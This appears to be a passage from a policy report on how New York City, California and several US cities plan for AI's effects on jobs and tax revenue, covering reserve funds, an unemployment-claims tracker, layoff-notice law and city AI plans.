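That match is weak evidence that AI is replacing New York's workers. Hiring and layoffs had both been low for about two years before the scenarios begin, and war and inflation also give employers good reason to delay hiring. The share of New Yorkers with jobs was at a record high in June. Levine's office found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 had risen to 7.3 percent in the year to March and, for the first time on record, was slightly higher than the rate for people of that age without a degree. One would expect this if AI were doing entry-level office work, but slow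 hiring for any other reason would also hurt new graduates.

The evidence on adoption is also mixed. A Census Bureau survey found that 16.8 percent of businesses in New York State used AI in early April, compared with 19.8 percent nationally. But the state accounted for about 9 percent of American use of Claude with only about 6 percent of the jobs. The most likely explanation is that adoption is concentrated in finance, information and professional services, where a few large firms employ many people and pay a large share of the city's taxes.

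Tax revenue does not yet show which scenario is occurring. In fiscal 2026 the best and worst scenarios differ by only $300 million, less than the $927 million by which Levine's office raised its forecast for that year's taxes between March and June. The scenarios first differ substantially in fiscal 2027, when Falls Flat would cut revenue by $4.2 billion. So far this has not happened. According to *DiNapoli urges NYC to build reserves as budget improves* (2026), the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, said in November that the city's revenue was still growing with help from record Wall Street profits. He also warned that AI was making financial markets more volatile, which could slow that growth.

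DiNapoli said the city had already committed much of the extra revenue to new spending in the current year, and BKReader's *NYC Comptroller Releases FY 2026 Financial Report* describes spending as growing faster than revenue. New York is therefore saving little of its gains from the AI boom for when the boom ends.

### The mayor, the Council and the governor

Levine told the Council's finance committee on 9 June that a burst AI bubble or large job losses from AI could reduce revenue by $9 billion to $14 billion, and that the proposed budget balanced only because of $6.1 billion in one-off measures. Three credit rating agencies had already lowered the outlook for the city's debt from stable to negative. He asked the Council to add to the rainy-day fund, which the mayor's plan left unchanged.

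Mayor Zohran Mamdani had already moved partway towards Comptroller Levine's position. As revenue improved, he dropped an earlier budget proposal that would have drained the rainy-day fund. Their joint statement of 17 June, *Comptroller Levine and Mayor Mamdani Release the Following Statement* (New York City Comptroller, 2026), supported giving the fund a formal structure and considering a clear target. Two weeks later, Mamdani and the Council agreed on a $125.8 billion budget that added $350 million to the general reserve, according to LaborPress' *Mayor Mamdani, Speaker Menin Reach Agreement on Balanced Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026). The general reserve is part of each year's budget and separate from the rainy-day fund, which still held only $2 billion in September.

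The mayor's position on AI itself is less clear. In July, McDonough (2026) wrote in *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* that the mayor avoided the technology personally while his government began to use it. By September, Mamdani was calling the latest AI news "incredibly alarming" but was not very specific about what the city could do, according to Edwards (2026) in *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad*.

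Most of the city's political activity since then has concerned regulation. On 5 October the City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI, with technology companies, former AI researchers and workers' advocates. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher told members that human extinction was possible. A week earlier, Samuel Levine, the city's consumer and worker protection commissioner, had set out the administration's approach, which relies on enforcing existing laws and making the city better able to challenge technology companies. McDonough's *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (2026) reports that the Council wants a leading role in regulating AI. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) also concentrates on regulation. These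 are reasonable concerns, but the city has much more control over its own savings than over AI companies.

Governor Kathy Hochul began a series of meetings with workers whose jobs AI might change. Two had taken place by late August, one of them for women in administrative and clerical jobs, according to News 12's *Gov. Hochul launches feedback sessions for workers impacted by AI* (2026). Women hold 84 percent of those jobs in the state. Researchers in London identified much the same group as exposed and less able to adapt, and Levine's scenarios can't distinguish these women from other workers. The state can learn from the meetings what these workers fear, but not how many of them will need help or when.

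The economist Arpit Gupta of New York University agrees that the city is unusually exposed. But his *How New York City Can Come Out a Winner in the AI Age* (2026) argues that preparing for losses is not enough, and that New York should try to attract firms that build AI products for law, finance, medicine and other industries already based there. If that worked, it would make the better scenarios more likely, but it would also tie the city's taxes even more closely to the AI industry. That dependence is already the main risk in the Falls Flat scenario.

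### How the fund's rules changed

The rainy-day fund dates from a 2019 vote, but until November 2026 nothing required the city to save a set amount. In July a commission appointed by Mamdani put a city charter change on the ballot. Voters approved it and four other proposals on 3 November, by wide margins according to the unofficial results in Hunters Point Ledger's *2026 NYC Ballot Results* (2026).

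The Commission on Government Efficiency's *Proposed Charter Amendments* (2026) sets a savings target of at least 12 percent of the previous year's tax revenue. By 1 May 2027, the mayor's budget office, in consultation with the comptroller, must publish a method for calculating deposits, and the first deposits under it are due in the fiscal year that starts that July. If the AI Falls Flat scenario followed its original timetable, its worst year for revenue would end before the city had to make any deposits.

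The requirement to save is also weaker than the charter's "shall" suggests. According to NYC Votes' official voter guide, *2026 Ballot Proposals* (2026), the city can spread deposits over several years or skip them in hard times, and the mayor and Council must still approve them in each budget. Levine had wanted automatic deposits in strong years. In the New York City Comptroller's *Statement from NYC Comptroller Mark Levine on Charter Commission Proposal* (2026), he objected that the proposal had not settled the rules for deposits and withdrawals or defined what counts as a reserve.

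The city can withdraw up to half of the fund in a year, or more if the mayor certifies a compelling need. The charter's examples of such a need include a recession, a disaster and a fall in total revenue, but not AI disruption, which Levine had asked to have included. The omission would matter most in the Job Replacement scenario, where revenue stalls for three years without falling. The list is not exhaustive, so a mayor could still certify a need, but would have to argue that slow growth qualified.

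The largest open question is whether the health trust counts towards the target. The charter lets the budget office decide which other funds to include. Based on fiscal 2026 revenue, the city is $2.9 billion short of 12 percent if the trust counts and $8.1 billion short if it doesn't. The trust is meant to pay for retired workers' health care, a liability of roughly $100 billion, so counting it would bring the city much closer to its target without any new saving. The budget office must show its draft to the Council speaker, the state comptroller and two other bodies, then publish it and hold a public hearing. To meet the May deadline, it will need a draft by about the beginning of March.

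## California's 2026 executive order and unemployment tracker

In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on AI and jobs that gave state agencies three to six months to study the problem and propose policy changes. The most visible result is the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, a public website that shows how many new unemployment claims each month come from people whose last job was exposed to AI.

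The tracker shows no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed workers. But claims from graduates in exposed jobs, and from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and were still above their earlier level in May 2026. The researchers who built the tracker could not say how much of the rise AI had caused.

New York's economists estimated job losses that might come by 2030, whereas California counts people who have already lost their jobs. A count depends less on judgement, but the state learns of layoffs only after they have begun.

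### What the order required

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) contains 14 instructions, each addressed to particular agencies or institutions, and seven have a deadline. This makes it much more specific than the report of California's 2019 to 2021 commission, which didn't specify who should carry out most of its proposals. The table lists the seven instructions with deadlines.

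| Deadline | Task | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Review of research on AI's effects on jobs, including early warning signs | Labour, business and finance agencies |
| 19 August | Dashboard based on unemployment insurance data | Employment Development Department |
| 15 October | Review of how union contracts deal with new technology | Labour agency |
| 15 October | Review of training programmes | Labour agency |
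| 15 October | Options for steering AI development towards the public good | Government Operations Agency |
| 17 November | Proposed changes to the state's layoff-notice law | Labour agency |
| 17 November | Review of the safety net, including severance pay, and plans to get more people into work sharing and training | Labour agency |

By early December the dashboard was the only one of the seven with a clear public result. The state launched it on 25 June, eight weeks early. The order requires most of the other work to go to the governor but does not require its publication, so the agencies may have met their deadlines without outsiders knowing. A public research review could have been especially useful to local officials choosing which data to watch, because it was supposed to cover the best early signs of job disruption.

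The order also requires the Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs unemployment insurance, to summarise twice a year until the end of 2027 what businesses say about technology's role in their hiring decisions. These summaries could fill a gap in the state's data. The order does not oblige any firm to answer, although the law firm Reed Smith describes the requirement as employer reporting.

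The order provides no money and creates no rights that a worker could enforce in court. Elena Baca, a lawyer who advises employers, told the Daily Journal that it was essentially a mandate for agencies to analyse and report back. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, told its clients that the order did not affect them yet.

Newsom's announcement went further than the order. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) lists "universal basic capital concepts", which would give people a share in the ownership of companies, among the policies the state would explore. The order does not use the phrase, and its closest task is to look at ways of supporting employee-owned firms. It also mentions programmes, possibly compulsory, that would direct part of AI companies' revenue to the public good, but that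 money would pay for useful AI projects rather than support for workers who lose their jobs.

The state's other spending has been small. According to the California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, California has spent nearly $750,000 on an AI strategy for its 45 local workforce boards, which provide training and help people find jobs. That is less than $17,000 per board. The state has also started a pilot course in basic AI skills.

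### How the tracker works

EDD built the tracker with the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*.

When laid-off workers apply for benefits, they choose their last occupation from a standard list. The researchers give that occupation two exposure scores:

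- Potential exposure uses the 2023 scores from Eloundou's team, with half credit for tasks that would need additional software.
- Observed exposure measures how often people use Claude for the occupation's tasks. It comes from Anthropic data released in February 2025, but the results did not change when the researchers used a newer version from March 2026.

The researchers then sort claims into three groups by occupation. Occupations in the top quarter of scores, including customer service representatives and software developers, count as highly exposed. Those in the bottom quarter, such as heavy truck drivers and nursing assistants, have low exposure, and the rest are moderate. The threshold for high exposure is 0.49 on the potential measure but only 0.107, or roughly a tenth of an occupation's tasks, on the observed measure. A worker counted as highly exposed on the observed measure may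 therefore have had a job that people mostly do without Claude.

The researchers count each group's initial claims by month and average them over three months. To compare groups, they set the level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to 100, so a reading of 150 means claims are 50% higher than they were that month. The charts omit March 2020 to January 2022 because pandemic claims were so high that they would obscure other changes. Users can break the figures down by education, age, gender, race, industry and 14 regions.

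These records have a clear advantage over a household survey because they cover everyone who files a claim. The state also publishes them quickly, with October's figures due on 12 November. EDD assigns people to the region where they live, which suits a council planning training or housing support but is less useful for estimating the effect on a business district whose workers commute from elsewhere.

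### Do office workers claim benefits?

The tracker would be of little use if well-paid workers did not apply for benefits. They have less reason to apply than lower-paid workers, because California pays up to half of previous earnings, capped at $450 a week, for at most 26 weeks. That replaces only a small part of a software developer's salary.

But between 2023 and 2025, 30.3 percent of initial claims came from occupations that are highly exposed on the potential measure. People with at least a bachelor's degree filed 46 percent of those claims, compared with about 6 percent of claims from the least exposed occupations.

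Hyman and colleagues also tested whether layoffs attributed to AI appeared in the data. They chose six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025, and whose explanation seemed plausible. They took the layoff dates from legally required notices. Before those dates, the six employers' workers filed about 100 claims a week in total. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for several weeks, with a disproportionate number from highly exposed occupations. After allowing for normal turnover, they estimate that 58 percent of affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks.

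This is good evidence that large layoffs of office workers reach the benefit system. It is weaker evidence that the tracker would give an early warning, because the researchers already knew which employers to look at and when, and an official who sees only the state totals would not.

### The findings in June

Statewide, claims from the three exposure groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 to May 2026, apart from the pandemic months. The highly exposed group's share of claims has risen 2.5 percentage points from its 2017–2019 level of 27.8 percent, an increase the researchers do not consider statistically significant. Studies of national survey data have also found no link between AI exposure and unemployment.

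Among people with a bachelor's degree, however, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to over 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, still almost a quarter above the November 2022 level and higher than before the pandemic. Claims from graduates in low-exposure jobs also rose, but by less. The researchers found a lasting rise in claims from educated workers in exposed jobs relative to both similarly educated workers in other jobs and less educated workers.

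The California Policy Lab's launch announcement, *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026), wrongly attributes the rise from 13,000 to between 16,000 and 22,000 claims to holders of master's degrees and doctorates. The full report attributes it to holders of bachelor's degrees, and its other figures support that. Highly exposed occupations produced about 52,000 claims a month in the summer of 2026. People with bachelor's degrees file 32 percent of such claims, or nearly 17,000, while those with higher degrees file 14 percent, or about 7,000.

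In the Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release and remained higher than in the rest of the state. Claims also rose sharply in 2023 in the information industry and in professional services, which employ many software developers. They stayed high in professional services but later returned to their earlier level in the information industry. The report's industry figures end in mid-2025, so they cannot show whether either industry was still laying off exposed workers in 2026.

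Hyman and colleagues found no large disproportionate rise by age, gender, race or ethnicity. The gender result is a little surprising, since women hold most of the clerical jobs that rank high on nearly every exposure score. One possible reason is that the layoffs were concentrated in technology firms, which employ more men than women. If AI starts to displace clerical workers in large numbers, the gender breakdown could be among the first parts of the tracker to change.

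### The figures since June

The latest update covers October 2026. According to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), the seasonally adjusted three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell from about 50,500 to 49,800 on the potential measure and from about 65,800 to 64,500 on the observed measure. The Lab judged both falls to be within the normal range, as it had the changes in July, August and September.

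In September's update, the unadjusted average fell by 4.4 percent on the potential measure and 9.1 percent on the observed measure, but seasonally adjusted claims rose slightly. An official who looked only at the unadjusted figures would have thought that conditions were improving.

The normal range is also fairly wide. In July the average on the observed measure rose by 2,200, and the Lab did not regard this as unusual. If employers laid off an extra 11,000 highly exposed Californians in one month and 58 percent of them claimed benefits, the roughly 6,400 extra claims would raise the three-month average by about 2,100, slightly less than July's rise. Three such months in a row would raise the average by 6,400, or about 10 percent, which would be easy to notice.

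The statewide figure is therefore better at detecting a lasting wave of layoffs than a single bad month. A smaller wave might show up earlier in the figures for one region or education group, as the Bay Area and graduate findings suggest. But officials who check dozens of subgroups every month will find some that have risen by chance.

### AI or the technology slump?

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut staff at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Both the staff cuts and ChatGPT's arrival would increase unemployment claims from Bay Area software developers, which makes the tracker's strongest findings the hardest to interpret.

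Hyman and colleagues call their results an "early, descriptive signal of potential AI-related disruption" and warn that they do not show what caused it. They accept that the initial rise in claims in 2023 probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic, and they mention high interest rates as another possible factor. They find the continued high claims in 2025 and 2026 harder to explain without AI.

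The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the original rise. Claims from graduates in exposed jobs peaked in July 2023, when few firms used the technology. The report cites figures showing that business adoption rose from under 10 percent in 2022 to over 50 percent by February 2026, and claims fell over much of that period. The average exposure of Bay Area claims also began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release, consistent with the separate finding that unemployment risk in exposed jobs worsened in early 2022.

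It is still possible that the technology slump caused the peak and that AI has since kept claims from returning to normal. Hyman and colleagues lean towards this view, writing that the continuing high exposure of claims in the Bay Area indicates that AI developments have played a role. That goes further than their evidence, because a long slump in technology hiring would also produce a lasting rise. Elsewhere in the report, they say that nobody can attribute such a rise to AI without knowing which firms had adopted AI.

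Two features of the method make the problem worse. The Bay Area finding uses the observed measure, which gives technology workers high scores because Claude's users are concentrated in technology jobs. A technology slump would hit the same workers. The tracker also counts claims without dividing them by the number of people in exposed jobs. If more California graduates work in such jobs than in 2019, they would file more claims even if each person's risk of a layoff were the same. EDD says it is working to combine the state's employment data with exposure measures, including new ones from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which could correct this.

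### What benefit claims miss

A firm that stops hiring does not create any benefit claims, so the tracker, like any count of layoffs, misses hiring freezes. This is a serious gap because the evidence so far that AI affects hiring is stronger than the evidence that it affects layoffs.

The tracker also omits new graduates who cannot find a first job, because workers must have earned enough in previous jobs to qualify for benefits. Its charts leave out people aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are small and erratic, but the downloadable spreadsheet includes them. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims from young people in exposed jobs. They point out that this does not contradict studies showing falling employment among young workers, because young workers are less likely to claim.

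The figures also exclude freelancers and other self-employed people. A copywriter whose clients have switched to ChatGPT might lose most of their income without appearing in the data. Others missing from the data include workers who find a new job quickly, those who give up looking, and immigrants whose legal status prevents them from claiming unemployment benefits.

The tracker counts new claims, so it doesn't show how long people stay out of work. If AI made it harder for displaced office workers to find similar jobs, the first sign might be longer unemployment rather than more layoffs. A state would need to know this because workers who run out of benefits after 26 weeks need more help than those who find work in a month. EDD presumably has data on how long people collect benefits, since it pays them each week.

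Finally, claimants report their own occupations, and nobody checks what they report. A worker who did two jobs for a small firm has to choose one. Errors in these reports probably have little effect on the statewide trend but could distort the figures for a small region.

London's planned early action system could cover some of these gaps, but it is not yet in place, while California has published monthly figures since the summer. California could cheaply fill part of the hiring gap by publishing job adverts for exposed occupations alongside the claims. EDD's summaries of what businesses say about hiring might also help, depending on how many firms respond and how frank they are.

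### Layoff notices as a source of data

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act already requires employers with 75 or more staff to give workers 60 days' written notice before laying off 50 or more within 30 days. Employers must give the same notice before certain closures and relocations.

WARN Act notices of large layoffs arrive much earlier than benefit claims. An employer planning such a layoff for 1 October must give notice by 2 August. The workers would file their claims in October, and the tracker would include those claims on 12 November, more than three months after the notice. The order asks the labour agency to recommend changes that would make the WARN Act a better source of early-warning data.

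Employers did not have to state in the notices whether AI was the reason, and a bill called SB 951 was meant to change that. An early version went much further than existing law, applying to layoffs of just 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce and giving affected workers a right to bid for other open jobs (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). Employers would also have had to report when they stopped hiring for a position because of AI. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they would have had to disclose details including the type of AI system, its supplier, why they used it, and whether it led to hiring for other positions.

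This hiring report would have been the most useful part of the bill for planners, since it covered the tracker's largest gap, but also the hardest to enforce. A mass layoff happens on a specific date, but firms leave positions unfilled for many reasons and rarely record a decision to eliminate them.

Legislators then narrowed the bill, and by 22 June it covered only layoffs of 50 or more workers that AI or other automation had caused "in whole" (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Few layoffs have a single cause. A bank that cut 200 jobs because of a merger, weak profits and new software could truthfully say that AI was not the whole reason.

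Newsom signed the final version on 30 September. Littler, an employment law firm, explains in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* that employers must make additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The size thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same. Neither Littler's summary nor the governor's announcement mentions any duty to report on hiring.

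Even in this form, the law could improve the tracker. Hyman and colleagues had to find their six AI layoffs through company statements and press coverage. With the new disclosures, they could match every declared AI layoff of 50 or more workers to the unemployment claims that followed, and see how many people filed and in which occupations and regions. They could then compare these layoffs with those at similar firms that did not blame AI, a comparison the tracker lacks.

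The quality of this data would depend on employers' honesty, and they have reasons to either overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs. A firm that wants to impress investors may attribute to AI cuts it would have made anyway, while one that fears bad publicity may blame the economy. Small firms are not covered. Connecticut and New York already require notice of AI-related layoffs, so California can check how often employers there report them before relying on the data.

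The signing came seven weeks before the labour agency's proposals for the WARN Act were due. Legislators changed the law without the advice the order had asked for, and any further changes will need a new bill. If the agency proposes covering smaller layoffs or hiring freezes, it will reopen questions the Legislature has just settled in employers' favour.

### Unions, employers and the bill on automated firing

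On the same day, Newsom signed SB 947, which forbids employers to rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss a worker (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). He had vetoed an earlier version the year before, according to an early CalMatters report (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, 2026).

Meanwhile, unions had told Newsom that their support for any presidential campaign would depend partly on a package of nine AI bills. According to Johnson's updated report, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026), they won seven and lost two that would have protected health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's union federation, welcomed the new laws but said there was still work to do, especially in health care. A spokesman for the AFL-CIO, the national federation, said it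 was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

SB 947 does little about displacement. It concerns who decides to dismiss a worker, so an employer could still replace a whole customer service team with a chatbot, as long as a person made the decision. The law also produces no data on how often this happens. SB 951 is more relevant to economic planning, but it lost most of its original content.

Employers had more reason to be satisfied with SB 951 than with its early version, because it kept the existing thresholds and penalties and dropped the hiring reports and displaced workers' right to bid for other jobs. Business groups had no reason to oppose the tracker, which imposes no requirements on them. The Bay Area Council, which represents employers in the region with the clearest rise in claims, welcomed it in *Keeping Track of How AI Impacts Employment* and said it reflected the council's lobbying.

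### What happens if claims rise

The governor's office says the tracker will help the state see where to provide job-search support, retraining and advice on health insurance. *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (Governor of California, 2026) calls it an early-warning system. But neither the order nor the launch announcement sets a level of unemployment claims at which this help would begin, or a budget for it. The Bay Area's claims had already been high for about three years when the tracker appeared, and the launch did not include a programme for the region.

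A simple rule would be enough to start with. For example, EDD could automatically release a fixed sum to the local workforce board if claims from highly exposed workers in a region were 20 percent above the same months of the previous year for three months running. The board would not have to prove that AI was the cause, because a laid-off programmer needs much the same help after a technology slump. Uncertainty about the cause, the tracker's main weakness, would then no longer delay the response.

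Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor will decide what to do with the labour agency's proposals. The tracker's timetable, on EDD's *AI and the Labor Market* page, currently ends with the release of December's figures on 14 January 2027.

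## What other cities and regions have planned

Few local governments have a team of economists like London's, a finance office like New York's or unemployment records like California's. Some American cities have instead published an "AI strategy" or "AI roadmap". In Long Beach, Aurora and Sacramento, these documents mostly cover how city staff should use AI, rather than how to plan for the local economy.

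Seattle is a partial exception. Its mayor's AI plan has no estimate of how exposed local jobs are. Consultants produced one four months later in a separate study of the city's economy, but the city left their estimate out of its own summary.

### Four city AI plans

The City of Long Beach (2025), a port city in southern California, published a strategy with four aims: to write rules for AI, train staff, win residents' trust and help departments try out AI tools. The strategy has 23 measures of success, one of which is that half of the city's employees will have attended training on its AI rules by the end of 2027.

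Long Beach also offers AI education to residents, so that they can use the technology in their "personal and professional lives". The city, which has more than 400,000 people, aims to reach at least 200 participants by the end of 2026. None of the 23 measures concerns residents' employment or pay.

Małgorzata Rejniak, who manages Long Beach's AI programme, says in the GovAI Coalition's *A Comprehensive Vision for Long Beach’s Work on AI* that she took time to develop these measures and get feedback on them. Her care is evident because anyone can check whether the city has met them, which was impossible for two of the five goals that California's commission set in 2021. The same approach would work for jobs. For instance, a city could set a target for the number of clerical workers who move to other work within a year of losing their jobs.

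*AI Roadmap* (Karumuri, 2025) sets out 23 steps for the city of Aurora between 2026 and 2029. One is a "workforce skills assessment" that covers only city employees. Aurora plans to use short surveys and interviews to find out what they know about AI, and to finish within weeks. Other steps include a chatbot for residents' questions, a public account of how the city uses AI, and a contest in which developers build tools with city data, but none is about residents' jobs.

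The chief information officer's introduction to Sacramento's *AI Strategy and Roadmap for 2025-28* describes a virtual agent for the city's non-emergency phone line, a policy on safe AI use, and staff training. The city's goal of keeping and creating good jobs is in a separate document, a workplan for the city council (City of Sacramento, 2026).

Mayor Katie Wilson's plan, *Seattle's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Vision* (Seattle Mayor's Office, 2026), focuses more on work. Wilson asks whether AI will free people from drudgery or "displace human labor in a way that renders us disposable". But the plan's firm commitments are about city offices. Employees can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat if they wish, and the city blocks AI tools it has not reviewed. On displacement, Wilson promises to discuss best practice with experts from across the country and to give workers a say in long-term planning.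 The plan sets no budget or deadline for either promise.

Wilson's predecessor, Bruce Harrell, had treated AI mainly as a local growth industry. When the City of Seattle (2025) launched its previous AI plan in September 2025, it advertised that the city was home to nearly a quarter of the country's AI engineers. The city council was more interested in the government's own spending and asked for a series of reports, in which Seattle IT, the city's technology department, described the cost of AI projects, the software in use and staff training.

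The table compares these plans with the economic study that Seattle commissioned, Formation's *Seawall* (2026).

| City | Document | City's own use of AI | Residents' jobs | Local exposure figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Beach | AI strategy, 2025 | Yes | AI education, nothing on job loss | None |
| Aurora | AI roadmap, 2026–29 | Yes | No | None |
| Sacramento | AI strategy, 2025–28 | Yes | Not in the introduction | None in the introduction |
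| Seattle | Mayor's AI vision, May 2026 | Yes | A promise to discuss displacement and skills | None |
| Seattle | *Seawall*, September 2026 | No | Yes | 42 percent above the national average |

Four cities are a small sample, but other places fit the pattern. *How San Diego built a foundation for AI at scale* (Andrews, 2026) describes how San Diego wrote an AI policy in 2024, trained its 13,000 staff in it and then gave them AI tools. New York City's AI action plan covers a steering committee and a public website, among other things, while the city's estimate of lost taxes came from the comptroller.

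The likely reason these plans don't forecast employment is that technology departments write most of them. Long Beach's came from its Technology and Innovation Department, and Aurora's chief information officer is responsible for its roadmap. These officials choose software and protect data, and forecasting employment is outside their usual work. Residents who want to know how their city is preparing for job losses are therefore more likely to find out from the plans of its economic development and finance offices than from its AI strategy.

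### The city as an employer

Even a plan limited to city offices affects some local jobs, because city governments employ many clerical and administrative workers. Los Angeles has given AI software to 27,500 employees. Long Beach wants its trials to save each staff member at least two hours a month. At two hours each, 80 employees would save 160 hours a month, about what one full-time employee works. Managers could use that time to answer residents faster, or they could leave a vacancy unfilled.

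San Jose shows why a city might be tempted to leave vacancies open. It has one city worker for every 111 residents, compared with one for every 69 in Oakland, according to the trade outlet GovTech. San Jose has trained staff in AI, partly to maintain services with so few people, without mass layoffs. Seattle has told employees that the tools it approves should not take their jobs, and Aurora plans to involve unions before it introduces AI.

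Cities could check their own staff records for an early fall in entry-level hiring. They know which departments use AI and how many clerical vacancies they advertise and cancel, information that California's tracker lacks for private firms. City offices are not typical of local employers, but the records already exist, so checking them would be cheap.

### Seattle's exposure estimate

Seattle's economic development office hired the consultancy Formation in 2025 to assess the city's economy. Using a composite score from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, Formation calculated that Seattle's mix of occupations was 42 percent more exposed to AI than the national average.

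The composite comes from principal component analysis, which merges several related sets of scores into one by capturing what they have in common. The result depends less on any one group of raters or language model, which helps when the separate scores disagree so much.

The method's percentages are hard to interpret, however, because its composite score has no natural zero. Suppose the average American job scores 0.5 and the average Seattle job scores 0.71, making Seattle 42 percent more exposed. Adding 1 to every score would not change the order of the occupations or the distance between them, but Seattle's 1.71 would be only 14 percent above the national 1.5.

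Other measures also show that Seattle is highly exposed, but they do not support a gap of that size. Seattle scores 57 on Indeed's index of job adverts, about 42 percent above the least exposed areas, so its lead over the average must be less than 42 percent. The full study's wording, that Seattle is "significantly more AI-exposed than the national average", is easier to defend than the number.

Formation's slides present the estimate alongside national evidence that AI is already reducing employment. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that employment fell 16 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI and 20 percent among young software developers. The finding is relevant to Seattle, which has many software developers, but it doesn't show how many young people in the city have lost work or failed to find it.

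The study's more distinctive local finding is how few employers Seattle depends on. According to *Building a Resilient Seattle Economy* (2026), the City of Seattle's fact sheet on the study, four firms account for a quarter of the demand for software engineers in the Seattle area, compared with 18 in San Jose and 39 in San Francisco. Exposure scores don't capture this difference. If one of San Francisco's larger employers stopped hiring programmers, the others could hire some of them, but a similar decision by one company in Seattle would affect a much larger share of the market.

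### A tax base that depends on ten companies

Seattle's finances depend on the same firms. Since 2021 the city has taxed large employers on what they pay their highest earners. It created this payroll tax, known as JumpStart, to fund affordable housing, small-business support and climate programmes, but now also relies on it for general operations. Ten companies pay three-quarters of the tax, and nine of them are in technology-related sectors, according to GeekWire's report on the study.

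Formation estimates that Seattle would lose about $50 million a year in JumpStart revenue, or $5,000 per worker, if a large technology company moved 10,000 workers elsewhere. Seattle expects a budget gap of $175 million next year, and a loss of that size would equal about 29 percent of it. Formation's example is about relocation, but the city would lose the same amount if the company replaced those workers with AI.

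JumpStart revenue would be a poor early warning of displacement, though. Companies pay the tax only on high earners' pay, much of which is stock. If a company stopped hiring beginners while its share price rose, it might pay more tax even as young people's job prospects got worse. Tax receipts were also a late signal in New York's Job Replacement scenario.

If technology shares fell, Seattle could quickly lose revenue from stock pay even if no company laid anyone off. The city would need to plan for this too, as New York did with its AI Falls Flat scenario, but Formation thinks Seattle cannot forecast the value of stock pay.

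Formation also connects AI to the question of whether Seattle's taxes are too high. At JumpStart's top rate, a software engineer who earns $650,000 costs a company about $17,000 more a year in Seattle than in neighbouring Bellevue, which has no payroll tax. Employers have accepted Seattle's costs because its technology workers are highly skilled, and Formation warns that AI could make that advantage less valuable. But it does not recommend cutting the top rate, which applies to at most three companies, because research on thousands of firms cannot predict what one dominant employer will do.

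Formation did not interview that employer. Ryan Donahue, a co-founder of the consultancy, told GeekWire that it interviewed no large companies directly because he expected their government affairs teams to give a predictable message. He may be right about taxes, but on AI, these companies know how many engineers they expect to hire over the next two years, and a city as dependent on them as Seattle should at least ask.

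### What Seattle did with the study

Formation advises that Seattle "should be most concerned about AI but most active in cleantech", meaning clean energy and low-pollution industry. It reasons that the city has almost no influence over how AI develops, but owns the electricity utility, writes the building codes, issues permits and controls much of the land that clean-energy firms need. Having more industries would also make Seattle less dependent on a few software companies. This advice would be sound at almost any level of exposure to AI, so the 42 percent figure makes the plan more urgent but doesn't determine it.

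Two of Formation's proposals for the first year are more directly about AI: a business-led commission on the risks to the city's revenue, with an emphasis on AI, and a senior member of the mayor's staff to run the city's work on AI.

Wilson released the study on 9 September with an executive order, which the Seattle Mayor's Office announced in *Mayor Wilson Takes Action to Build a More Resilient Seattle Economy*. She created a task force of business, labour and community leaders, asked for a proposal for an investment fund, told departments to use their assets to support new industries, and ordered simpler permits. Neither the announcement nor the fact sheet mentions AI. According to the announcement, the study's findings are not city policy, although Wilson called the study "fantastic" on local radio the same day.

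The task force could study how much tax the city would lose if ten companies needed fewer engineers, but it has the much broader stated job of holding industry meetings and looking for ways to strengthen the economy.

### What city leaders told the National League of Cities

Many cities are at an earlier stage than Seattle. In *Local Economies in Motion*, Corianne Rice (2026) of the National League of Cities, an association of American city governments, summarises a September discussion among municipal leaders. The gap they mentioned most often was the lack of a citywide AI policy. One leader had no clear idea which city programmes were using AI.

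The leaders also described graduates with qualifications for jobs that do not exist locally, while employers in biotechnology, health care and manufacturing could not fill vacancies. This mismatch has little to do with AI, but it affects how well a city could cope with displacement. Health care and factory work score low on exposure to language models, so displaced office workers could fill some of those vacancies, though they would need new qualifications and might have to accept lower pay. The leaders repeatedly described community colleges as trusted partners in training workers, and the colleges would probably do much of the retraining.

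Other participants worried that residents of neighbourhoods without good broadband would struggle to take online courses, which are the main form of help many cities offer.

Rice reports, without giving a source, that 96 percent of mayors are interested in using AI but only 9 percent of local governments have a formal AI policy. The forum was a conversation rather than a survey, so it shows what some leaders worry about but not how common each problem is.

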